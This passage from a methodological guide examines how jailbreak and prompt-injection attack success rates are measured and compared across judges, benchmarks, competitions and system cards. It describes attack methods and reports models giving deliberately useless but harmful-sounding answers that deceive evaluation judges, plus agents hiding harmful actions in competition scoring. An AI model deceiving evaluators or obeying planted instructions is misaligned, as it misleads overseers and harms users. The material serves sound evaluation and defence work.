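### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate the usage policies of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. When sent once without a jailbreak, these requests already "succeeded" 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%.

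Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that a model could answer without violating the policies, on any reasonable reading of them. One request in the adult category is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

They also compared the ten political requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular groups. Answering would clearly break the policy for only one request and clearly not for two, while the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write persuasive scripts for calling constituents, without naming a campaign or an audience. In the example replies that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one clear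 violation and responded to the two harmless requests by asking for more information. Chu and colleagues nevertheless presented success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's ban.

Harmless requests in a test measure how cautious a model is, so they can make the more helpful model look less safe. Suppose 30 of the bakery's 100 recipes are printed in a free leaflet. Model A refuses to give them out, and model B gives out all 30, as it should. Of the 70 real secrets, A leaks 40 and B leaks 35. A's attack success rate is then 40% and B's is 65%, although B leaks fewer secrets.

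Differences between companies' policies can also be mistaken for differences in safety. If model A's developer forbids campaign speeches and model B's developer allows them, B will write the speech and A won't, and the test will count B as less safe. To compare the two models, the tester needs one definition of harm for both, even if it matches neither company's policy.

The source of the requests matters even when they all look harmful. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, applied nine kinds of attack to requests from two public sets and sent them to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. According to one fixed judge, the model did not refuse in 58.1% of cases with requests from one set and 42.8% with requests from the other. Matching the kinds of harm in the two sets reduced the gap from 15.3 points to 11.4, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. A reader who compared one model's published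 score on the first set with another model's published score on the second could mistake such a gap for a difference between the models.

A high success rate for plain requests is a reason to recheck the list. It doesn't prove that the requests are harmless, because a model with little safety training will answer harmful ones too. The tester also shouldn't select requests based on which ones one of the two models refuses. If the list contains only requests that model A refuses when asked plainly, A's success rate for plain requests is zero by construction.

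Another solution is to use only requests that are unambiguously harmful. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie et al., 2025) is a set of such requests, including how to build chemical or biological weapons. Attacks were less effective at getting harmful answers to these than to the requests in three older sets. Differences in policy matter much less with such a list, but it is a poor guide to how models handle subjects such as political persuasion, where people disagree about what is harmful.

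### How the judge's errors enter the score

Let *a* be the true rate, the share of attempts that really succeed. The judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. The measured rate adds the successes that the judge recognises to its false alarms:

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

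Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can produce different attack success rates for two equally vulnerable models. In their example, attacks on each model actually succeed 50% of the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies, but the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

The judge's error rates follow from these figures. At a true rate of 50%, the judge's accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 80% means that TPR − FPR = 0.60. The score is the average of TPR and FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for one model and 1.20 for the other.

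| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of the real successes against A and wrongly counts more failed attacks on B as successes. A tester who checked only the judge's accuracy would think it treated the two models alike.

If the error rates are the same for both models, subtracting one score from the other gives

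expected gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on both models, a true gap of 20 points in attack success rate is measured as 12. As long as its TPR is higher than its FPR, such a judge shrinks the gap but doesn't create or reverse one. For ranking models, a mediocre judge with the same error rates on both can therefore be better than a more accurate judge whose error rates differ between them.

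*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the false-positive rate of its automatic grader depended on the target model. Google's Gemini models often asked the attacker clarifying questions without revealing anything harmful, and the grader counted some of these replies as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive safe way of replying that two judges often misclassified as compliance.

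A model's writing style can also hide successful attacks from a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) showed that small changes to replies could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that a judge missed, even though the changed replies were just as harmful. If half of the attacks on a model succeed, a 24-point increase would lower its measured attack success rate by 12 points.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues point to one attack for which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

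### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate the human labels that shortens it. For the two models above, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both 50%.

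The formula requires human labels for a sample of replies and separate error rates for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of error rates assumes that the judge errs equally on every model. Suppose the tester averages the rates for A and B and uses a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23% for both. The corrected scores are 38% and 62%, so the correction widens a false gap of 14 points to 23.

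The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. A judge with a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45% gives every model an expected score between 45% and 55%, however safe the model is. If the measured score is 50%, plus or minus three points, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. A measured score of 43% would give a corrected rate of −20%.

Even with a fairly good judge, correcting the scores makes them less precise. Suppose the tester in the example sends 200 requests to each model, and people label 50 real successes and 50 real failures from each. The 95% interval for the difference between the models extends about 10 points either way before the correction and about 24 afterwards. Even if the tester knew the error rates exactly, it would still extend 16 points, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies the ordinary sampling error. The corrected scores are about right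 on average, but a test of this size could only distinguish models whose success rates are far apart.

### Eight judges and the same replies

The choice of judge can change a score by far more than most differences between models. Bin Safi had eight language models judge the same 900 replies from Qwen2.5-7B, using the same instructions to sort them into refusals, evasive answers, compliance and gibberish. The share marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

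One of the eight judges, Llama-3.1-8B, marked none of another 900 replies, from Google's Gemma-3-12B, as compliant. It still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78.0% of them, but a judge that labeled every reply a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%, because the reference judge marked that share as refusals. Many of the attacks disguised the request as fiction or history, and the smaller judges tended to label harmful answers in these disguises as evasive.

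Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge used each label, which takes no extra work. For example, the judge Llama-3.1-8B labelled 180 of Gemma's replies as evasive and none as compliant, which is a good reason for someone to read those replies.

The attack success rate also depends on how success is defined. According to the reference judge, Qwen did something other than refuse in 52.0% of its replies but complied in only 16.9%, and a paper could report either figure as the attack success rate. Some replies are hard to classify as either refusal or compliance. For example, a model asked how to steal card data might explain how to protect it. When Claude Opus 5 was the judge, counting such replies as evasive instead of as refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

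All eight judges found less compliance from Gemma than from Qwen, by between 0.8 and 6.6 points. The human labellers put compliance at 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, but their samples were equivalent to only about 59 and 33 independent replies, too few to show that the judges were wrong. The judges may still share the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't proof that their ranking is correct.

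### Judges that did little better than chance

A much larger human check suggests that judges do make some of the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies to 100 harmful requests. The replies came from four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, under five attacks. Three of the attacks send the plain request repeatedly, rewrite it iteratively, or change its text at random. The other two optimise a string of characters, one of them using a judge's feedback.

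The researchers then tested four widely used judges on 2,746 of these replies, chosen so that half the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the replies. On replies to plain requests, the judge from the HarmBench benchmark was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

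Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't solve the problem. On a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, one judge scored a random harmful reply from Llama higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining the judges didn't help much either, because on several requests they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

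These results are less alarming than they look because Schwinn and colleagues tested the judges mostly on hard cases. To save labelling effort, they first ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and asked people to label only the replies it flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which nearly any judge gets right, and left only harmless replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Suppose an attack produces 900 obvious refusals and 100 hard cases. A judge that gets all the refusals and 55 of the hard cases right would be 95.5% accurate overall, but only 55% accurate on a set containing just the hard cases.

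The paper also describes 78% of the labelled replies as harmful, but its counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, which makes 22% harmful. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were false alarms. The paper gives the total once as 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, got much better results from six judging methods on two smaller sets of human-labelled replies. The best method, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It judged 92% of the replies correctly in one set and 95% in the other, with false-positive rates of 6% and 4%. The HarmBench judge, which did badly in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, was 88% accurate on the first set. This contrast suggests that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the replies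 it judges, so its accuracy on one test may not hold on another.

JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, which came from the paper that introduced JADES, but it also did best on the second, which came from a competitor's paper. Neither set is large, and Mu doesn't report separate error rates for each target model, which are needed to compare models.

Mu's results also show why a judge can look accurate on one model and mislead on the next. One method, from JailbreakBench, flagged about 85 of the 330 replies in the second set. It caught 55 of the 73 real successes, missed 18, and wrongly flagged 30 other replies. Most of these errors cancelled out, so its estimated success rate of 26% was close to the true 22%. With the same error rates, it would give an estimate of about 12% for a model on which no attacks succeeded, and about 50% for a model on which 60% succeeded.

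### How repeated attempts collect false alarms

The chance of at least one false alarm grows over repeated attempts by the same formula as the chance of a real success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, with the judge's false-positive rate per reply in place of *p*. If that rate is 2% and the judge's errors are independent, a recipe that never leaks has a 64% chance of counting as leaked after 50 replies. To correct ASR@k, the tester has to measure the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates per goal, at the same *k*. As *k* grows, the false-positive rate per goal approaches 100%, until no correction can recover the true rate.

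A flagged reply is also less likely to be a real success when the model is safer. Suppose that the judge flags 90% of real successes and 1% of failures. If one in ten of model B's replies leaks a recipe, 91% of B's flagged replies are real leaks. If only one in a thousand of model A's replies does, 8% of A's flagged replies are real leaks. An attack that stops at the first flagged reply will then record many false successes against A, and A's measured advantage will shrink or disappear.

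The random-change attack in the study by Schwinn and colleagues used up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison of attacks, it had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. In the earlier example of two models with a true rate of 50%, the corrected rates would be 38% and 45%. Schwinn and colleagues couldn't estimate the missed successes because nobody had labelled the replies that StrongREJECT classified as safe.

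### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that instead of refusing harmful requests, some leading models sometimes give answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong or harmless in practice.

Some models respond to harmful requests with answers that look harmful but are useless. These answers fooled every judge Panfilov and colleagues tested that saw only the model's output. Models differed unpredictably in their tendency to give such answers, even within the same family, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. If model A refuses a request and model B gives a fake answer that fools the judge, the judge counts a successful attack only against B. An upgrade that made B better at faking could raise its attack success rate further without giving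 attackers anything useful.

Panfilov and colleagues could reliably detect the deception with *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Developers and anyone testing an open-weight model can use these probes, but an outsider comparing two closed models can't.

Some researchers are training models to fail in this way on purpose. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught three models to prefer misleading or nonsensical answers if an attack gets past their other defences. In one example, a model asked for help with hate mail tells the user to find invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four common judges marked this answer as harmful, but a human did not. On Qwen3-8B, the training slightly lowered the ordinary attack success rate, and people found the answers that still got through less usable. An ordinary judge would therefore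 miss part of the benefit. Pandey and colleagues released 5,000 such answers for testing judges. They consider large judges accurate but too slow, and cheap ones fast but inaccurate.

Whether a fake answer counts as a successful attack depends on what the tester is measuring. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to score willingness to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. The bakery's owner, who wants to know whether a rival could bake the bread, would count a fake recipe as a failed attack. A comparison should use one of these definitions throughout, and the people checking the judge have to use it too. If the definition requires a useful answer, they also need the expertise to recognise one, or a reference to check it against, such as the owner's recipe cards.

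### Checking the judge on each model

The most direct remedy is for people to read a sample of each model's replies without knowing which model wrote them. Many comparisons lack this. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models using two automated judges that the researchers had not yet checked against human labels. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a human check, which showed that its main judge often mistook refusals for compliance but seldom mistook compliance for refusal. An average accuracy would not have shown this imbalance.

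With only 100 goals per model, the tester can have someone read every reply that the judge counts as a success. If the reader rejects it, the attack continues until the reader confirms a success or the attempts run out. This removes the judge's false alarms, so the tester can set the judge to flag more replies and miss fewer real successes. Someone still has to check a sample of the goals with no confirmed success. If they check 50 such goals and find no missed success, up to about 6% of all such goals could still have one, by the rule of three.

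Human labellers make mistakes too. When two of Bin Safi's labellers read the same replies, they gave the same label to 85% of Qwen's and 79% of Gemma's. Two people should therefore label part of the sample, and the same people should label replies from both models.

If nobody can read that many replies, the tester can require several flagged replies per goal, as Schwinn and colleagues recommend. The counts in their study imply that a flagged reply has a 22% chance of being a real success. Ten flagged replies would then give a 92% chance that at least one is real, if the judge's errors are independent. Often they won't be, since a judge that mistakes Gemini's clarifying questions for compliance will probably do so all ten times. The stricter rule also excludes goals that the attacker achieves only once in a thousand attempts, which may be the ones that matter if the attacker is patient.

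Graded scores address a different problem, partial answers. StrongREJECT gives refusals zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. The MLCommons benchmark separately scores making harm seem legitimate and materially enabling it, so that a disclaimer doesn't cancel out the help that follows it, as Maple and colleagues explain. Rating how specific and convincing a reply is doesn't catch fakes, however, because a good fake is both, and StrongREJECT was one of the four judges that the invisible stamps fooled.

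An average of graded scores can also hide what an attacker got. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, model A gives 40 complete recipes and model B gives 80 lists of ingredients without quantities, each worth half a point. Both average 0.4, but reporting the number of replies at each grade would show the difference. If the tester converts the grades to a success rate, the ranking depends on the threshold. Counting partial answers gives 40% for A and 80% for B, while counting only complete recipes gives 40% and 0%. The tester should therefore fix the threshold before seeing the results. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* counts partial answers as harmful, a rule chosen after the judge's results were available. It also reports the rate without partial answers, so readers can check whether the rule changes the order of the models.

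## What published model rankings hold fixed

The bakery's owner probably can't afford to test two models and would look for a published ranking instead. Rankings come from academic leaderboards, public attack competitions, government evaluations and *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Each can support a narrow claim that depends on what the organisers kept the same for every model, but none can show which model is safer in general.

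### Academic leaderboards

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for published rankings. HarmBench ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, using 510 harmful requests. It gave every model the same limit on reply length and used one trained classifier to judge the replies. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, a common judge and a public leaderboard, to which researchers submit the prompts their attacks produced.

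Because they share requests and a judge, these results are much easier to compare than figures from separate papers. But neither benchmark could keep the attack the same for every model. Researchers could run gradient-based attacks directly on Llama 2 but could only transfer the resulting strings to a closed model such as GPT-4, so a lower rate for GPT-4 may just mean that the strings transferred poorly. The benchmarks can therefore show that Llama 2 resists a gradient-based attack better than Vicuna, another open-weight model, but not that GPT-4 does.

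JailbreakBench also lets researchers tune their own attacks before submitting them. They have a reason to make their attack look strong but no reason to tune it equally hard against every model, so the leaderboard is better for ranking attacks than for ranking models.

The leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, a current successor, does hold the attacker fixed. In the random search described earlier, the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks was 4.5 percentage points higher for Grok 4.5 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 6.2 if the combinations are treated as independent. This supports the claim that random combinations of known techniques jailbreak Grok more often than Gemini.

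*FrontierBreach*, a newer leaderboard from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor generates its attacks from attack chains seen in the real world and verifies the results with deterministic checks, which avoids the random variation of a language-model judge. The company advertises leading attack success rates on models from every provider and describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

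That success shows Gemini 4 Carbon can fail, but high success rates don't make a benchmark better at ranking models. If its designers had kept refining attacks until the most resistant model failed, the benchmark would include attacks fitted to that model. A buyer would need to know how much work went into developing attacks on each model.

### Public competitions

In a public competition, hundreds or thousands of people try to break several models, usually for prizes. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that a challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 1.47% to 6.49%.

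A later Gray Swan competition tested prompt injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which involved coding, using software tools or operating a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are the share of attempts that succeeded, rather than the share of goals achieved. If participants had spread their attempts evenly across the models, each model would have faced about 21,000, and a 0.5% rate would mean about 105 successes. Those successes could all come from one scenario or be spread across all 41, so the rate alone doesn't show how many kinds of harm an attacker could cause.

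The definition of a successful attack was also unusually strict: the agent had to carry out the harmful action and leave no clue of it in its final reply to the user. An agent that obeyed the planted instruction and then mentioned it would count as having resisted. Two models could therefore carry out the same number of harmful actions and get different scores because one reports them more often. A report is valuable if the user can undo the damage, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent customers' addresses to a stranger.

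Participants in open competitions usually choose which models to attack, and this alone can make equally safe models look different. Suppose experts succeed in 5% of their attempts on both model A and model B, and beginners in 1%. If experts make 20% of the attempts on A and 80% of those on B, the success rates are 1.8% for A and 4.2% for B. Experts might prefer to attack B because it is famous, or because breaking it earns a bigger prize.

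Prizes also influence what people do after they succeed. If each new scenario earns points, someone with an attack that works in one scenario will try it in all the others. In the prompt-injection competition, some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. A single strategy could therefore account for many of a model's recorded failures.

A model added to a competition late faces more experienced attackers. Suppose practice raises attackers' chance of success on any model from 1% in the first month to 2% in the second. With equal numbers of attempts each month, a model tested in both months has an attack success rate of 1.5%, while an equally safe model added in the second month has a rate of 2%. The late model can instead look safer than it is if its developer has trained it on attacks from earlier rounds.

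These problems probably can't explain the whole gap between 0.5% and 8.5%. In the example with experts and beginners, even the most uneven choice of targets could produce only a fivefold difference, but the gap in the competition was 17-fold. Random variation doesn't explain it either. With 21,000 attempts, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points on a rate of 0.5%. The true margin is wider because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, but it would have to be many times wider to matter.

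The competition is therefore good evidence that participants found it harder to make Opus 4.5 do harm unnoticed than to make Gemini 2.5 Pro do so. It is much weaker evidence about how models with similar scores compare, because a twofold difference could easily come from who attacked which model.

### Replaying attacks from a competition

Gray Swan also turns its competitions into benchmarks by replaying successful attacks against new models. Every model then faces the same attacks, so it no longer matters which models the participants preferred.

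In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers helped build. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attacks were chosen because they worked on many of the models in a competition. The score is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

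| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

This is one of the better published comparisons between developers, because it used the same scenarios, attacks and number of attempts for every model. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include filters. Such filters would normally lower the attack success rates against the other models, so they are unlikely to explain Claude's lower rates.

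The source of the attacks matters more. Anthropic warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable because that model took part in the competition that supplied the attacks. The same problem could apply, to a lesser degree, to a model that resembles those in the competition, because a replayed attack is a transfer attack, developed against one model and used on another.

The benchmark also has too few scenarios to rank models finely. If the score is an average over scenarios, Opus 5's 2.0% could come from a single scenario in which attackers succeed 56% of the time. One more scenario like it would double the score, so the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 means very little. The 18-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to dismiss because it would take at least five scenarios to produce.

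The benchmark is therefore evidence that an attacker using injections from this collection is much less likely to succeed against Opus 5 than against GPT-5.6 Sol. That matters to a company worried about attackers reusing injections that have worked elsewhere. The benchmark doesn't show how the two models would compare against an attacker who tailors new attacks to each one.

### Three well-known figures for Claude Opus 4.5

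Anthropic replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), with the IPI benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible ART score for several releases. Three widely quoted attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 come from ART: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* correctly attributes all three figures to Gray Swan's benchmark. Vellum, a software company, traces the 4.7% to a combined test of direct and indirect attacks. VentureBeat mistakenly presents the figures as results in coding environments, from an attacker that learns from its failures.

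According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, ART replays competition attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. The combined test includes planted instructions, direct attempts to override the model's rules, and jailbreaks for harmful content. Every model had a lower attack success rate when Anthropic counted only planted instructions. An agent that only reads a company's incoming email mostly faces planted instructions, so 63.0% is probably too high an estimate for that use.

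Anthropic reports coding results separately. They come from tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers.

| Model and setting | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% |

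VentureBeat's article wrongly labels 63.0% as Opus 4.5's attack success rate in coding and gives 70% for Sonnet 4.5, so a reader might conclude that the two models are almost equally easy to break. The coding test actually gave 10.0% for Opus 4.5 and 70.0% for Sonnet 4.5.

The ART attack collection allows a narrow comparison of models from different developers. With one attempt, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 was therefore the hardest of the three to break with a single attack from the collection.

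### When developers' figures come from different tests

VentureBeat's article also has a table that compares one-attempt success rates in coding across developers. It gives 4.7% for Opus 4.5, from ART; 89% for GPT-5, from tests by two security companies, SPLX and NeuralTrust; and 5% for OpenAI's older o1, from a test for malicious code. The three tests used different attacks and criteria for success, so the table can't rank the models. VentureBeat acknowledges elsewhere that differences in method make direct comparison difficult.

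A fairer way to compare developers would be to run one adaptive attacker against all their models. Anthropic's July card reports Shade results only for Claude models. OpenAI has a trained attacker, GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in July 2026 after OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Since GPT-Red learned by attacking OpenAI's models, using it unchanged on Claude would test how well its attacks transfer. A fair comparison would need to give it the same amount of extra training against each developer's model.

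### Four rankings in one system card

Comparing models from one developer is easier because the developer can run the same tests on all of them. Even so, the ranking can depend on the task. The July card gives results for four Claude models on four prompt injection tests. The figures below are for the models with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

| Model | IPI benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 200 attempts | Browser, 10 attempts |
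|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

The last three columns show the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, but at least one attack succeeded against it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 had the highest attack success rate on the IPI benchmark and the lowest in coding and browser use. The bakery's owner would need to know what the agent will do before choosing between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

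Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in all four tests. The coding result is the hardest to interpret, because Anthropic trained Shade on the scenarios using an earlier set of models and then used it against the newest ones. If that earlier set included Opus 4.8 or a closely related model, the attacks would work better against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 5, and some of Opus 5's advantage would come from Shade's training.

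The computer-use test is a useful check because Anthropic optimised the attacker directly on the test cases. Opus 5 failed in one of 14 scenarios, compared with seven for Opus 4.8. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers in environments that the models had never seen in training, and Opus 5 again did much better. Similar results against different attackers are better evidence than the result of any single test.

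Smaller gaps are much less certain. In coding, attackers broke Opus 5 in 13 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in seven. If the results were independent, a 95% interval for this 15-point difference would run from about −4 to 34 points. Results for each scenario would allow a paired comparison, which might narrow the interval.

A model's settings can also change the result. In coding, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.0% of attempts with extended thinking and 17.4% without it. In the browser test, attacks succeeded more often with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). A comparison should use the setting that customers will use, or report both.

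### Government evaluations

Government testers don't sell any of the models they compare, which removes one reason to attack a competitor's model harder. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

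With a common jailbreak technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In tests of agents, R1-0528 was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. CAISI described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so these figures don't come from DeepSeek's weakest model.

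An 86-point gap is far too large to come from sampling a few unusual requests. It supports the claim that, in 2025, someone who tried this well-known jailbreak would have succeeded much more often with R1-0528 than with the American models. That claim is useful because a user with little skill might well try a well-known jailbreak first.

The gap would probably be smaller against a skilled attacker. American developers may have trained their models to resist common jailbreaks, and the earlier MetaSecAlign results showed how much of such an advantage can disappear when the attacker adapts. CAISI's result therefore doesn't show how much harder the American models would be to break for an expert who had several days.

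A reader cannot judge the importance of the 12-fold ratio without knowing the underlying rates. Two agents that follow malicious instructions 48% and 4% of the time differ by a factor of 12, but so do two with rates of 1.2% and 0.1%. For a bakery with a few hundred customers, only the difference between the first two agents would matter much.

Besides national origin, the two groups also differed in how users can access the models. DeepSeek releases its weights, so anyone can run its models without the company's filters. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss has downloadable weights. Users reach the other three through services whose operators can add filters and block accounts. Such a comparison can be fair to a customer choosing between products even though it doesn't isolate how well the models' own training works.

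### What each comparison keeps the same

| Comparison | Same for every model | What may differ between models | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests, reply length, judge | Whether researchers fitted an attack to the model or transferred it | Which open-weight model better resists a given attack |
| Timm and colleagues' random search | Known techniques, 1,000 random combinations | Filters and prices | Which model falls more often to random combinations of known techniques |
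| Prompt-injection competition | 41 scenarios, definition of success | Who attacked, how often and with how much practice | Every model can fail, and very large gaps are probably real |
| IPI benchmark | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks, number of attempts | Filters, resemblance to models in the competition | Which model is less likely to fall to attacks from this collection |
| Shade coding test | 40 scenarios, attacker, 200 attempts | Resemblance to the models the attacker trained on | Which Claude model better resists this attacker |
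| CAISI jailbreak test | Common jailbreak technique | Training against that technique, filters | Which model gives more to someone using that technique |

### The model and its filters

Companies rarely deploy a model alone. Anthropic adds *probes*, which look for planted instructions in the material an agent is about to read. In some products it also adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A ranking of models without these safeguards can differ from a ranking of the complete systems.

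This happened in the July coding test. Without probes, attackers broke Mythos 5 in eight scenarios and Opus 5 in 13. With probes, they broke Mythos 5 in 11 and Opus 5 in four. The probes probably didn't weaken Mythos 5, since attackers' success rate per attempt against it fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the rise from eight to 11 scenarios is more likely to be chance. But the probes cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 by about two thirds, which made it the safer of the two systems in this test.

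Better safeguards can also matter more than a better model. In 2025, Anthropic published attack success rates for several models used in a browser, with no safeguards, older safeguards and newer ones. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards and 1.4% with the newer ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8% and 1.9%. Attacks therefore succeeded about a quarter as often on Sonnet with the newer safeguards as on Opus with none.

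The new safeguards also shrank the gap between the two models from 5.8 points to 0.5. Each rate is based on between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts, so a half-point difference could be due to chance. These results would have given someone using Anthropic's browser extension little reason to prefer Opus, but they would have given a developer building an agent without the safeguards a good reason to prefer it.

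Those rates count only the attacks each model encountered. Anthropic chose this method because models navigate websites differently and don't all reach the pages containing attacks. The resulting rate measures how well a model resists an attack it sees, but not how often a user comes to harm. Suppose one model reaches 80% of planted attacks and obeys 8% of those, while another reaches 40% and obeys 12%. The first model has the lower published rate, but it carries out 6.4% of all planted attacks, compared with 4.8% for the second. For the July card, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always sees the attack, so models no longer differ in how many attacks they see.

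Sometimes the system under test includes a second model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes prompt-injection tests in which a classifier can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, which then answers in place of Fable 5.1. The score therefore reflects what customers get rather than Fable 5.1 alone.

Such a fallback can make some results worse. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 with the same fallback, the combined system was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because the older model, Opus 4.8, behaved worse. Anthropic still considers the combination safer overall, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing serious harm.

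### When the test or the model changes

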